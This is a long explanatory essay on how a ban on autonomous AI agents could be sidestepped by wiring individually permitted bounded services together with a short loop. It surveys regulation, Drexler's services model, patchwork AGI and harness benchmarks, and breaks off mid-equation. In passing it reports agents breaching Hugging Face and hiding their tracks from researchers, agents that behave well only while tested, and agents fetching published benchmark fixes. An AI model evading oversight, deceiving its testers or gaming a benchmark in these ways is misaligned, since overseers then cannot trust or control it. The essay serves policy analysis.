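# Evading AI agent restrictions by splitting autonomy across individually permitted services

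## What does it mean to split an autonomous agent across permitted services?

A *bounded service* is an AI system that delivers a limited result for a given task, using limited resources in limited time. It might translate a contract or sort a month of invoices, then stop. An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own next actions without a person approving them. For example, an agent asked to lower a company's electricity bill might compare tariffs, write to suppliers and sign a new contract within a week.

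Some researchers want the law to forbid the more capable agents. Such a law would presumably still allow bounded services. A person could then build a *split system* by joining several bounded services, each permitted on its own, so that together they act like the forbidden autonomous agent. *Glue code*, an ordinary program, passes outputs from one service to the next and decides when to call each. The *orchestrator*, a program or model, assigns work to the services and keeps track of the overall goal. In a simple split system, one short program does both jobs.

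Developers already build agents this way for reasons unrelated to law. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes two designs for an agent based on a large language model. In one, the model decides each action. In the other, an external controller breaks the task into subtasks, hands each to a model, and coordinates the answers. The second design becomes a split system if the subtasks go to separate permitted services. The broader view of AI as a collection of services, with agents as only one class of product, comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

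Researchers disagree about how sharply services differ from agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and what it can do in its environment. Osmond and Jego (2026) reject this sliding scale in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven regulatory and policy frameworks. In their view, autonomy begins when a developer, instead of calling a model once, runs it in a loop where it repeatedly reasons, acts and observes the result. On this view, a state-of-the-art model that only writes text on request has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with permission to alter a database has a great deal.

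The loop account is the more useful of the two for the question of splitting, because it gives a regulator a place to look. The difficulty is that in a split system the loop is in the glue code connecting the services, which may contain no AI and may have been written by someone other than the AI firms.

### Why draw a legal line here

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) makes the clearest proposal for such a line. It starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward signal. If such a system plans over long periods far more effectively than people do, and people control its reward and will at some point withhold it, the system has a strong incentive to remove their control if it gets the chance. The paper extends this argument to long-term planning agents in general, whether or not reinforcement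 learning produced them.

Normally a regulator would let a firm build an agent, test it, and refuse a licence if it failed. Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to uncover these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. Osogami gives two possible reasons. The agent may recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, or it may behave well until a fixed date after its release. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

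A bounded service raises this worry much less. A translation job that ends in four minutes gives the system no long period to plan over, and a person can check the result before anything else happens. This is a reason to draw the legal line between services and agents, and it explains why a lawmaker who accepts the argument might still want to encourage services.

Researchers disagree about where exactly the line should fall. Cohen and colleagues would count a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers used enough training resources that it could potentially show the dangerous capabilities. Osogami objects that they don't specify how much is enough, and that training is the wrong thing to measure because much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from computation during use. Osogami would instead regulate systems by how far they act on their own. Osogami argues that a single action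 is harmless in normal conditions, because developers can identify and remove harmful ones in advance, and that a few actions together are not much worse. Nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is harmless, so Osogami would prohibit such sequences.

The simplest version of that rule works by induction. If experience has shown that every sequence of up to T−1 actions has very low risk, sequences of up to T actions are similar enough that a regulator may treat them as low risk too. Agents may then take T consecutive steps without a person involved. Only experience with those longer runs can justify the next extension. Of the published proposals, this is the closest to a plain time limit on unattended work.

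Other papers have suggested similar limits. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) raises the idea of barring systems above a threshold of agency from certain sectors, including energy, finance, health care and the military. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes enforceable limits on agency, modeled on emission standards and thresholds for nuclear material. Both development and deployment would have to stop beyond those limits.

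Each of these proposals measures a system, so each depends on knowing where one system ends and the next begins. Osogami raises this problem in criticising limits on computation at the time of use, because one run may store its results and another may pick them up, which makes it unclear what a single run is. A count of consecutive actions has a similar problem, since five services taking turns would each take one step and stop.

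### Whether any country has such a law

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have banned autonomous agents as such. Osmond and Jego found in March that no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI existed in major treaties, statutes or regulations. The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI statute in their survey, does not define an agent.

Several US bills come near the subject. The most sweeping would ban AI based on its capabilities. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the banned systems as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An agent of ordinary ability could run for a month without meeting that definition. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written its rules. Its penalties,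 up to 20 years in prison, matter for splitting because they would also apply to anyone who attempts to circumvent the prohibitions. When the sponsors unveiled the bill in September, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress. That same month, Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a separate bill against models that improve themselves or change their own objectives or shutdown controls. That bill also targets capabilities, and has no limit on how long a model may work alone.

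The bills that do mention agents would make them safer and leave them legal. An attack that summer on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, helped prompt the bills. Wright's *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents broke in, divided the tasks among themselves and hid their tracks from human researchers. After the breach, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed new security standards (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). They want national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). A bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) would require developers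 of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Senator Mark Warner would set up a federal registry of trusted agents with duties like those of a fiduciary, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, and such a registry makes sense only if agents are lawful.

China's policy has been to encourage unattended work by agents. The one episode there that looks like a ban came in July 2026, when ByteDance and Alibaba moved to switch off the "agents" that users had made in their Doubao and Qwen apps, just before new national rules took effect. Those rules concern humanlike interaction, as Chen explains in *Are we human?* (2026), and Stanciuc's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) calls the products companions. A national standard in June gave agents digital identities to cut costs and get more businesses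 to adopt them, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). In November, 20 organisations led by a state research academy signed a voluntary pact on agents. Its eight measures include shared infrastructure for connecting different agent networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

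### A running example: five services and one week

No real statute works as an example, so this section uses a hypothetical one. It would forbid any AI system from pursuing an open-ended goal for more than 24 hours without a person approving its next steps. The 24-hour limit is arbitrary, and any other limit would raise the same problem.

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants sales to keep rising, a goal with no natural end. The owner subscribes to five services from five firms, and each service finishes every call within ten minutes.

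| Service | What one call does | Why the service stays within the law |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reads the goal and the latest results, returns one next step | Takes no action and stops after one answer |
| Memory | Stores a result or returns earlier ones | Keeps records all week but pursues nothing |
| Web and code actions | Carries out the one step it receives | Never receives the overall goal |
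| Checking | Compares the result with the step, returns pass or fail | Judges one result and stops |
| Scheduling | Returns the time for the next round | Picks a time, never an action |

A short program connects the services. It sends the goal to the planning service, passes the proposed step to the action service, sends the outcome to the checking service, stores it in the memory service, gets the time to continue from the scheduling service, and repeats. This program is the glue code, and because it also holds the goal and assigns the work, it is the orchestrator.

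The program makes 1,000 calls in a row, or 200 rounds of five. If every call uses its full ten minutes, that is 10,000 minutes, about 167 hours, or just under seven days. The 24-hour mark falls after call 144, and the other 856 calls all happen beyond it. No person has approved anything since the owner typed in the goal. (Faster calls change the count and little else: at one minute each, 1,000 calls last less than 17 hours, and the program needs more than 1,440 of them to pass the limit.)

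It is unclear whether anyone has broken the law. Each of the five services is an AI system, but none works for more than ten minutes at a stretch, 1/144 of the legal limit. The planning service comes closest to pursuing the goal, since it reads the goal every time, but it returns one suggestion and stops. The short program runs for the whole week, but it is an ordinary loop with no AI in it, so the prohibition on AI systems does not obviously apply.

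One could argue that the five services and the program together are "an AI system", since the imagined wording doesn't specify whether a system must come from one firm. A firm that sells a checking service would want to know beforehand whether a customer's program can make that service part of an offence. If officials and courts apply a *component-by-component rule*, which judges each product or service separately and never the combination, everybody in the example is innocent. The alternative is an *aggregate-function test*, which considers what the combination does as a whole, whoever supplies the parts. The week of work is plainly over the limit under that test.

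Adding up the length of each firm's calls would also help somewhat. If the calls are divided evenly, each firm answers 200 of them for this customer, so one firm's calls alone can total 33 hours and 20 minutes over the week, which exceeds 24 hours. But the imagined law doesn't require adding them up.

### Three ways a split system comes about

The same five services and the same loop can have quite different histories.

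In the case of *deliberate evasion*, the shop ran a single agent until the law came into force. Its managers, who knew the rule and still wanted what it forbids, then had the agent rebuilt as five services and a loop so that no part would reach the 24-hour limit.

*Innocent assembly* produces an identical system, but the owner has never heard of the law. The services were cheap and each did one thing well, and a friend wrote the program in an afternoon. Osmond and Jego describe a customer in a similar position, who takes a freely available model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database, which fundamentally changes how much agency the system has. The example requires no bad motive, and a rule that depended on motive would not apply to the shop owner. But if the danger lies in a week of unattended optimisation, it is the same in both shops.

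The third possibility is a *market of services that nobody directs*. One firm's pricing service buys forecasts from another firm's service. The forecasts prompt a third firm's purchasing service to place orders, the orders move prices, and the pricing service reads the new prices and asks for another forecast. This can go on for months. Each firm set up only its own part, and nobody decided that the whole should exist. Unlike in the other two cases, no owner typed in an overall goal and nobody wrote a program to pursue one. Osogami allows for something close to this, noting that agents may interact by chance and that one may reuse another's stored results without knowing where they came from. It is doubtful that such a market is a split system in the strict sense, because that requires the services to act together as an agent, and an agent has a goal. A regulator who worries about long unattended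 activity may care little about the distinction.

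## How could bounded services add up to an autonomous agent?

Autonomy can be divided into functions, and outside suppliers can provide nearly all of them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, divides an agent into four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface for observing and acting, and a "policy generator" that uses the other three to decide what to do next. Foster does not count a language model that only answers requests as an agent, because it keeps no memory or goal between requests. A law about unattended work has reason to add two more functions: checking results and continuing without a person's prompt.

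| Function | What a separate service could supply | What the glue code still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a goal | Turns a loose wish into a clear written goal, once | Keeps the text and sends it with every request for a plan |
| Planning | Reads the goal and the latest results, returns a next step | Asks again after each result |
| Remembering | Stores records and finds the relevant ones | Triggers the saving and the looking up |
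| Acting | Carries out one instruction | Passes on the instruction, with the owner's permissions |
| Checking results | Compares an outcome with the instruction | Sends failures back for a new plan |
| Continuing unprompted | Returns a time for the next round | Is running at that time and starts the round |

Planning, memory, action and checking are all available as ordinary services. Holding the goal and continuing to pursue it are harder to hand over, because a bounded service stops by definition. For example, a scheduling service can return "nine tomorrow morning", but something has to be running at nine to act on it. Whatever services the customer buys, the glue code ends up handling these two functions, which only requires storing a sentence and repeating a loop.

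Engineers designed services to respond to a client's request and then return control to the client, so the client always takes the initiative. Foster gives the example of scientific services, where a human researcher chooses which ones to combine and call. A program can take the researcher's place without any change to the services.

Acting also requires authority, which Foster distinguishes from capability. An action service may be able to send an email or spend money but not be permitted to do so for every purpose. Existing access controls check one operation at a time. In the online shop, the owner's passwords and bank card authorise each step, and no control checks whether the two-hundredth step serves the purpose the owner provided them for.

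Even planning can be divided among services. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) sketches a system in which one service supplies a model of the world, another plans and a third decides, each pursuing only a short-term goal. Drexler lists still smaller pieces, such as predicting the outcome of an action or whether people would approve of it. Suppose one service proposes ten possible steps for the shop, another predicts what would follow from each, and another scores each prediction against the owner's goal. That takes 21 calls, each of which answers a question. A line of code then compares the ten scores and picks the step with the highest, so no service has recommended a step.

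### Why Drexler thinks services are not one agent

Drexler argued in chapter 6 of *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system of services is not equivalent to an agent maximising a single goal, though he knew that people could join services together. He was arguing against a common assumption in AI safety that a set of very intelligent systems would in effect behave as one.

The argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called its utility. Drexler accepts that a good service may meet these conditions, but points out that meeting them can be trivial. A system that acts only once meets them because it has no other choices to be inconsistent with. A fixed translation program also meets them, however much information about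 the world it contains. Meeting the conditions is therefore weak evidence that a system pursues anything beyond its immediate task.

A group of services is also hard to treat as a single agent. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and rational agents who interact can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Some services exist to oppose each other, with one proposing an action and another criticising it. Services that are fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes, which rules out one kind of collusion. A client can also consult one service and not its competitor, so treating the whole set as a single entity assumes a limit on communication that doesn't exist.

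Chapter 26 applies the idea to engineering design, which seems to need an agent because it involves modelling the world, planning and talking to people. In Drexler's breakdown, a conversational front end turns the client's words into a rough concept, and another layer turns the concept into a technical specification. The core then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, drawing on a library of earlier ones. No component has the job of improving itself or optimising the state of the world. Human engineers organise design work in much the same way.

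I find these arguments convincing that services need not turn into an agent, but they are much weaker as evidence that someone who wants an agent couldn't build one from those services.

The shop has one goal, which the owner typed, so there is no need to combine five separate utilities. The services can work together without colluding because every message goes through the owner's program. The design example also keeps a person at both ends, since a client asks for a design and then chooses whether to build it, whereas the shop's program carries out each suggestion itself. Drexler concedes in chapter 6 that people could join services to produce the behaviour of a complex agent, even that of a single general system.

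Chapter 27 gives a different reason for optimism, that people will want to keep the important decisions. Drexler expects competition to push "tactical" choices to AI where speed matters, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but strategic decisions allow more time. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, which a person can choose from even under time pressure. Senior decision makers will probably keep their authority, because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

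This leaves a lot uncovered for a law on unattended work. Most of what the shop's program does in a week, such as setting prices, running advertisements and ordering stock, is tactical by this standard. The owner chose the strategy on the first day, and the program has been carrying it out since. The prediction is also about senior people with a great deal to lose, and a shopkeeper who wants to save time has weaker reasons to stay involved.

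In section 14.4 of the report, Drexler warns that people could use advanced services to build general, autonomous, self-modifying systems, the kind of agent that safety researchers fear most. In section 14.8, he warns that joined services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Because "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents", he calls for research on how to design stable and transparent systems of services, and for research that borrows from the theory of agents to learn what an accidental one would look like. In the same section, he describes people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, as a particularly difficult problem, of which the shop is a small example.

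### Is a plan maker a service?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of Drexler's report on the discussion site LessWrong in January 2019. In the comments, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI safety, asked why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to a plan executor, then connect the executor to the internet so it could reach any other service it needed. Drexler had argued that a general agent would be more complex than a system of services, and Dai could not see where the extra complexity came from.

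Dai's example was a request for a plan to cure cancer. The planner would finish within its limits, but the plan could still involve deceiving people who might stop it, or worse. A person who read the plan could reject it. Dai imagined a builder in a hurry who removes that person from the process and tunes the planner to write for machines.

Shah replied that a plan maker qualifies as a service, since it delivers a bounded result in bounded time. Shah also thought Drexler would not call Dai's combination a general agent, because nobody had trained the combination as a whole towards one goal and its aim would depend on the user's request. Any dangerous subgoals would be "one level up", in the plan itself rather than the planner, and people could inspect the plan for them. Shah felt this made the problem easier but admitted being unable to say exactly why.

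Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, doubted that Drexler would allow so broad a request. On McCluskey's reading, people would break "cure cancer" into narrower tasks, and senior decision makers with access to strong planning services would probably restrict those services. Services open to the public would presumably be too limited for random people to assemble into an agent. Combining a self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound dangerous to McCluskey, who nevertheless wanted a better argument than a few minutes spent looking for risks.

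Shah seems to be right about the definition, which is awkward for lawmakers because a law that permits every bounded service also permits the planner. Later events have supported Dai's view on access. McCluskey's list sounds harmless because nothing on it can plan across subjects, but anyone can now ask a general language model for a plan on almost anything. This does not mean the public can assemble the superintelligent agent that the commenters had in mind, but they could easily assemble one of ordinary ability. Shah is partly right about safety, since plans do pass between services as text that a person could read, but nobody in the shop reads it.

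### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since argued, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), that a group of less capable agents coordinating with one another may reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single model does. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis" and define AGI as a system able to perform any task that people can routinely perform.

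In one example, four agents produce a financial analysis report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

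The reasons to expect more of this are mainly economic. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialized ones and need something to direct work among them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let AI systems find and use each other's skills. If connecting systems stays expensive, fewer will connect and general ability will arrive later. If it becomes nearly free, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it. General ability could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could borrow or buy skills from each other.

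When they wrote, most models could handle only software tasks of under three hours, so a group of agents looked like the obvious way past the limits of one model. That premise is now weaker, because leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The cost argument still holds, because a business has no reason to use an expensive generalist where a cheap specialist will do. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and present the orchestration of specialised agents as the foreseeable path to AGI, arguing that such a system can break a task into small parts and match each to a suitable agent.

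The financial report is an example of combined capability, not combined autonomy. The four agents delivered a limited result for a given task and then stopped, so together they behaved like a bounded service. They would act as an autonomous agent if Agent A had a standing instruction to keep an investor's portfolio growing and a loop to carry it out. A regulator worried about unattended work could reasonably ignore the first arrangement but care a great deal about the second.

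Tomašev and colleagues worry most about systems that emerge by accident, because developers who build one on purpose can at least add safeguards. A split system designed to get round a law fits neither case well, because its developer builds it on purpose but does so to avoid a safeguard.

They also point out that a patchwork may include people. If the AI agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow jobs, the system still meets their definition in a weaker sense. This matters for any rule that relies on human involvement. The shop's program could pay a photographer for new product pictures every day, and the photographer would take part without approving anything.

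### When does a combination have a goal of its own?

Many combinations of services do not resemble an agent. An office might send each incoming invoice to a translation service, then a data-entry service, then a filing service. In a pipeline like this, a person chooses the steps and their order, and the program follows them. A sensible law would not restrict such pipelines.

Foster distinguishes carrying out a course of action from generating one. Kubernetes operators, programs that keep a cluster of computers in a specified state, run indefinitely and act without prompting, but Foster does not count them as agents because a developer fixed in advance what they do in each situation. If the shop replaced its planning service with a rule that cuts prices by 2% whenever daily sales fall by 5%, the program could run for a year and still not be an agent in this sense. Unlike the loop that Osmond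 and Jego describe, the rule has no model that reasons about what it observes.

The distinction matters for safety because an inspector can examine a fixed course of action before anyone uses it. A generated one does not exist yet, so the inspector can only examine the system that will generate it. Foster treats the difference as a continuum from fixed procedures, through rules with adjustable settings and then planners, to open-ended generation, so a law would have to draw a line somewhere along it.

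The difference shows when circumstances change. If an advertising platform suspends the shop's account, the invoice-style pipeline reports an error and the price rule goes on cutting prices. The version with a general planning service finds the failure in its records and proposes writing to past customers instead. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls this ability "functional agency", which means taking actions directed at a goal, modelling their outcomes, and adapting when the link between action and outcome changes. According to the paper, interactions can give a system a high level of functional agency even when its parts are much simpler, but designers have to create the conditions for this.

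*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar point with termites. It may be unreasonable to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but we can predict the colony's behavior very well by assuming that the colony has that goal.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise this idea in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when its behaviour can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action *a*, the critic predicts its reward, *y* = *q*(*a*), and the world then returns the true reward, *r*. The actor tries to maximise *y*, while the critic tries to minimise the gap between *y* and *r*. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, although neither part maximises *r*, a simpler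 model with one agent maximising *r* faithfully describes the whole system.

Their result also explains why a standard analysis of the actor and the critic separately finds that neither has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, although the system as a whole appears to have one. This is the clearest formal example I know of what a component-by-component rule can miss.

 

The same paper tests how much the method of joining matters, using a simulation in which 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much pollution to allow. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and measured how well a model that treats each country as one agent predicts the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline that assumes no change. The one-agent model cut the error by 95.0% under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, which charges voters for the effect they have on others, and by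 88.6% under median voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. The simulation is a deliberately simple proof of concept, but it suggests that the rule for combining the parts, which in a split system is the glue code, can determine whether the whole behaves like an agent.

One of their theorems may favour the services, depending on whether an analyst models the software or the shop's plan. It shows that if the rule governing each part stays the same whatever happens to the rules governing the others, then, under a technical condition on how the simple model represents the inputs, the whole cannot be an agent in any interesting sense. Most services are fixed in this way, at least for a week, since nobody retrains them between calls, but the plan changes from round to round as the planning service reads new results. The theorem gives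 a lawyer little help in choosing which of the two to model.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural tests for goals depend on contestable definitions of "goal" and "agent", and that the causal diagrams researchers use for these tests fail beyond toy examples. Looking inside a model instead assumes that it stores its goals somewhere a researcher can find them. The paper proposes that goals need not be inside an agent, and that goal-directed behaviour can arise from interaction with the environment. This is less of a problem for the shop, because the owner typed the goal and the program stores it as text. It is a serious problem for a market of services that nobody directs, because no such text exists. Everitt and colleagues similarly concluded that each service in Drexler's model looks like an agent, but that the overall system does not naturally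 fit that description.

### One general model, called many times

In the shop's week, the program calls the planning service 200 times. If that service is a general language model, it keeps nothing between calls, and each answer is a separate piece of bounded work. But every call includes the same goal and the record of what has happened so far. Because this text provides the continuity, the owner could switch to another company's model on the third day, and the new model would continue the work from the same goal and records.

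Foster describes a modern agent as a stateless model inside a persistent loop that builds up a memory and acts on the world. The shop has the same parts in the same arrangement, so it is an agent by Foster's definition, even though the parts come from different firms.

The five services do not contribute equally to that result. A fixed timetable could replace the scheduling service with little effect. Without the checking service, the program would make more mistakes but still pursue the goal. Replacing the general planner with a fixed rule, however, would turn it back into something like the price-cutting program. The program's autonomy therefore depends heavily on whether one component is a general model.

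A lawmaker who restricted the planner, as McCluskey expected senior decision makers to do, would burden a very large number of harmless users, because the same model also plans holidays and revision timetables. A single request for the shop's next step may look much like any other request for business advice, which would make it hard to restrict only the agent's requests. Leaving general planners unrestricted, however, would permit the most important part of the forbidden agent.

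The split version may still be less dangerous than the long-term planners that Cohen and colleagues want to ban. Nobody has trained the shop's five services together towards one goal, so the goal is only a sentence in a file that the owner can edit or delete. Shah relied on this difference when answering Dai. It is unclear how long the difference will last. Another commenter under the summary of Drexler pointed out that separate services could send their errors back to a shared model, which would learn from all of them. Such a system would fall somewhere between separate tools and a single trained agent.

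## How much code does the joining take, and what does splitting cost in performance?

In the online shop, the glue code only had to store a sentence and repeat a loop. Most AI coding agents run on a similar loop. A program sends a language model the task and a description of the tools the model can use. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run on a computer. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record of the exchange, and sends the longer record back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies that it has finished or the program reaches a limit on steps or spending. Engineers call such a program a *harness* or *scaffold*.

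METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, runs most of its long-task tests in two harnesses: ReAct, which is the plain loop, and Triframe, which looks more like a split system. Before every action in Triframe, one model call suggests a strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The program then carries out the highest-rated action.

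### A hundred lines of Python

mini-SWE-agent is a tiny harness for programming work. It gives the model one tool, the command line, and keeps every message in one growing list. In July 2025 SWE-bench, a project that publishes tests of programming ability, announced that this program of 100 lines had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software.

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found seven jobs a harness can do, including running the loop, managing memory, controlling permissions and coordinating sub-agents. In about 100 lines, mini-SWE-agent does all of them except coordinating sub-agents, and it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues also wrote a 90-line harness for others to copy.

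These counts include only the code a programmer has to write. mini-SWE-agent uses an existing library to call different companies' models, and it can run any program already on the computer through the command line. A split system would also depend on other people's software.

The program has stayed small while its scores have risen. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard showed 97.0% with Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because scores were so near the ceiling. Command A, a weaker model on the same leaderboard, solved only 7.8% in the same harness, though Osmond and Jego may still be right that a loop gives even a weak model a good deal of agency.

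Vals AI also tested a few models in commercial harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the problems in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. GPT 5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The commercial harnesses were cheaper, with Claude Opus 4.8 costing $0.67 per problem in Claude Code and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT 5.5 costing $0.65 in Codex and $1.36 in mini-SWE-agent.

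Small gaps like these may be noise, since repeated runs of the same set-up can differ by up to 6 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compared each change of harness with a plain rerun, using seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and another harness, OpenCode. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of problems, the same as when rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another.

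The absolute scores are less reliable than the comparisons because the problems and their solutions are public. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

METR's results matter more for a law on unattended work, because its tests run without any human input. It compares harnesses by a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long the tasks it can complete take people. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of METR's statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, and METR did not consider that difference significant either. METR suggests that the commercial products are at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although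 no user was present.

Longer tasks do not seem to need a larger program either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page, the benchmark gives models up to 20 hours per task in a minimal harness.

Other researchers have found much larger effects. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models on a leaderboard that tests models in multiple harnesses. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to one made for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a test in which changing the harness moved a model's score on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, by up to 28 points. Epoch AI, a research group, has said that the harness matters as much as the model's raw abilities on SWE-bench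 Verified.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues compared mostly specialised harnesses with one general harness, and acknowledge that their results depend on that baseline. A poorly connected harness can also look poorly designed. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Badly fitting glue code can greatly lower a strong model's score, though the code needed for a good fit can still be very short.

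### Where dividing the work helps and where it hurts

In most of these harnesses, a single model reads the whole record and chooses every action. A split system might also divide this reasoning among several models.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did both. The researchers kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

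| Work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then merges their findings. Minecraft planning has to happen in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite and crafted the wall in three turns. A team of agents assigned one to the recipe, another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting, which was the only necessary step.

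Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that a team of agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The statistical support is weak, because the effect loses significance after a correction for having only six benchmarks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Their team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

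The team's orchestrator never received the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. A team without this flaw might have performed better, but anyone who joins services from different firms risks the same flaw, since each firm knows only its own tools.

*PACE* (2026) pools many such experiments. In 358 comparisons with a single attempt by one agent, teams were about 3 percentage points behind on average and were ahead in 37%. Against one model allowed several attempts, they were about 5 points behind and ahead in 24%.

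The law could not rely on this penalty. Kim and colleagues count a system as a single agent if one model does all the reasoning in one loop, however many tools it uses. The shop nearly meets that definition, because its action, memory and scheduling services do work that an ordinary agent would leave to tools. Only the checking service adds a second judgement to the planner's.

How much splitting reduces performance therefore depends on where the builder divides the agent. Separating a planner from its tools reduces it very little, because ordinary agents already have that separation. Dividing the planning itself usually lowers performance, except in work like financial analysis.

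### Lost context and coordination costs

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains part of the loss with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's record, and *M* the message that one agent in a team writes from *C* and passes to the next. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

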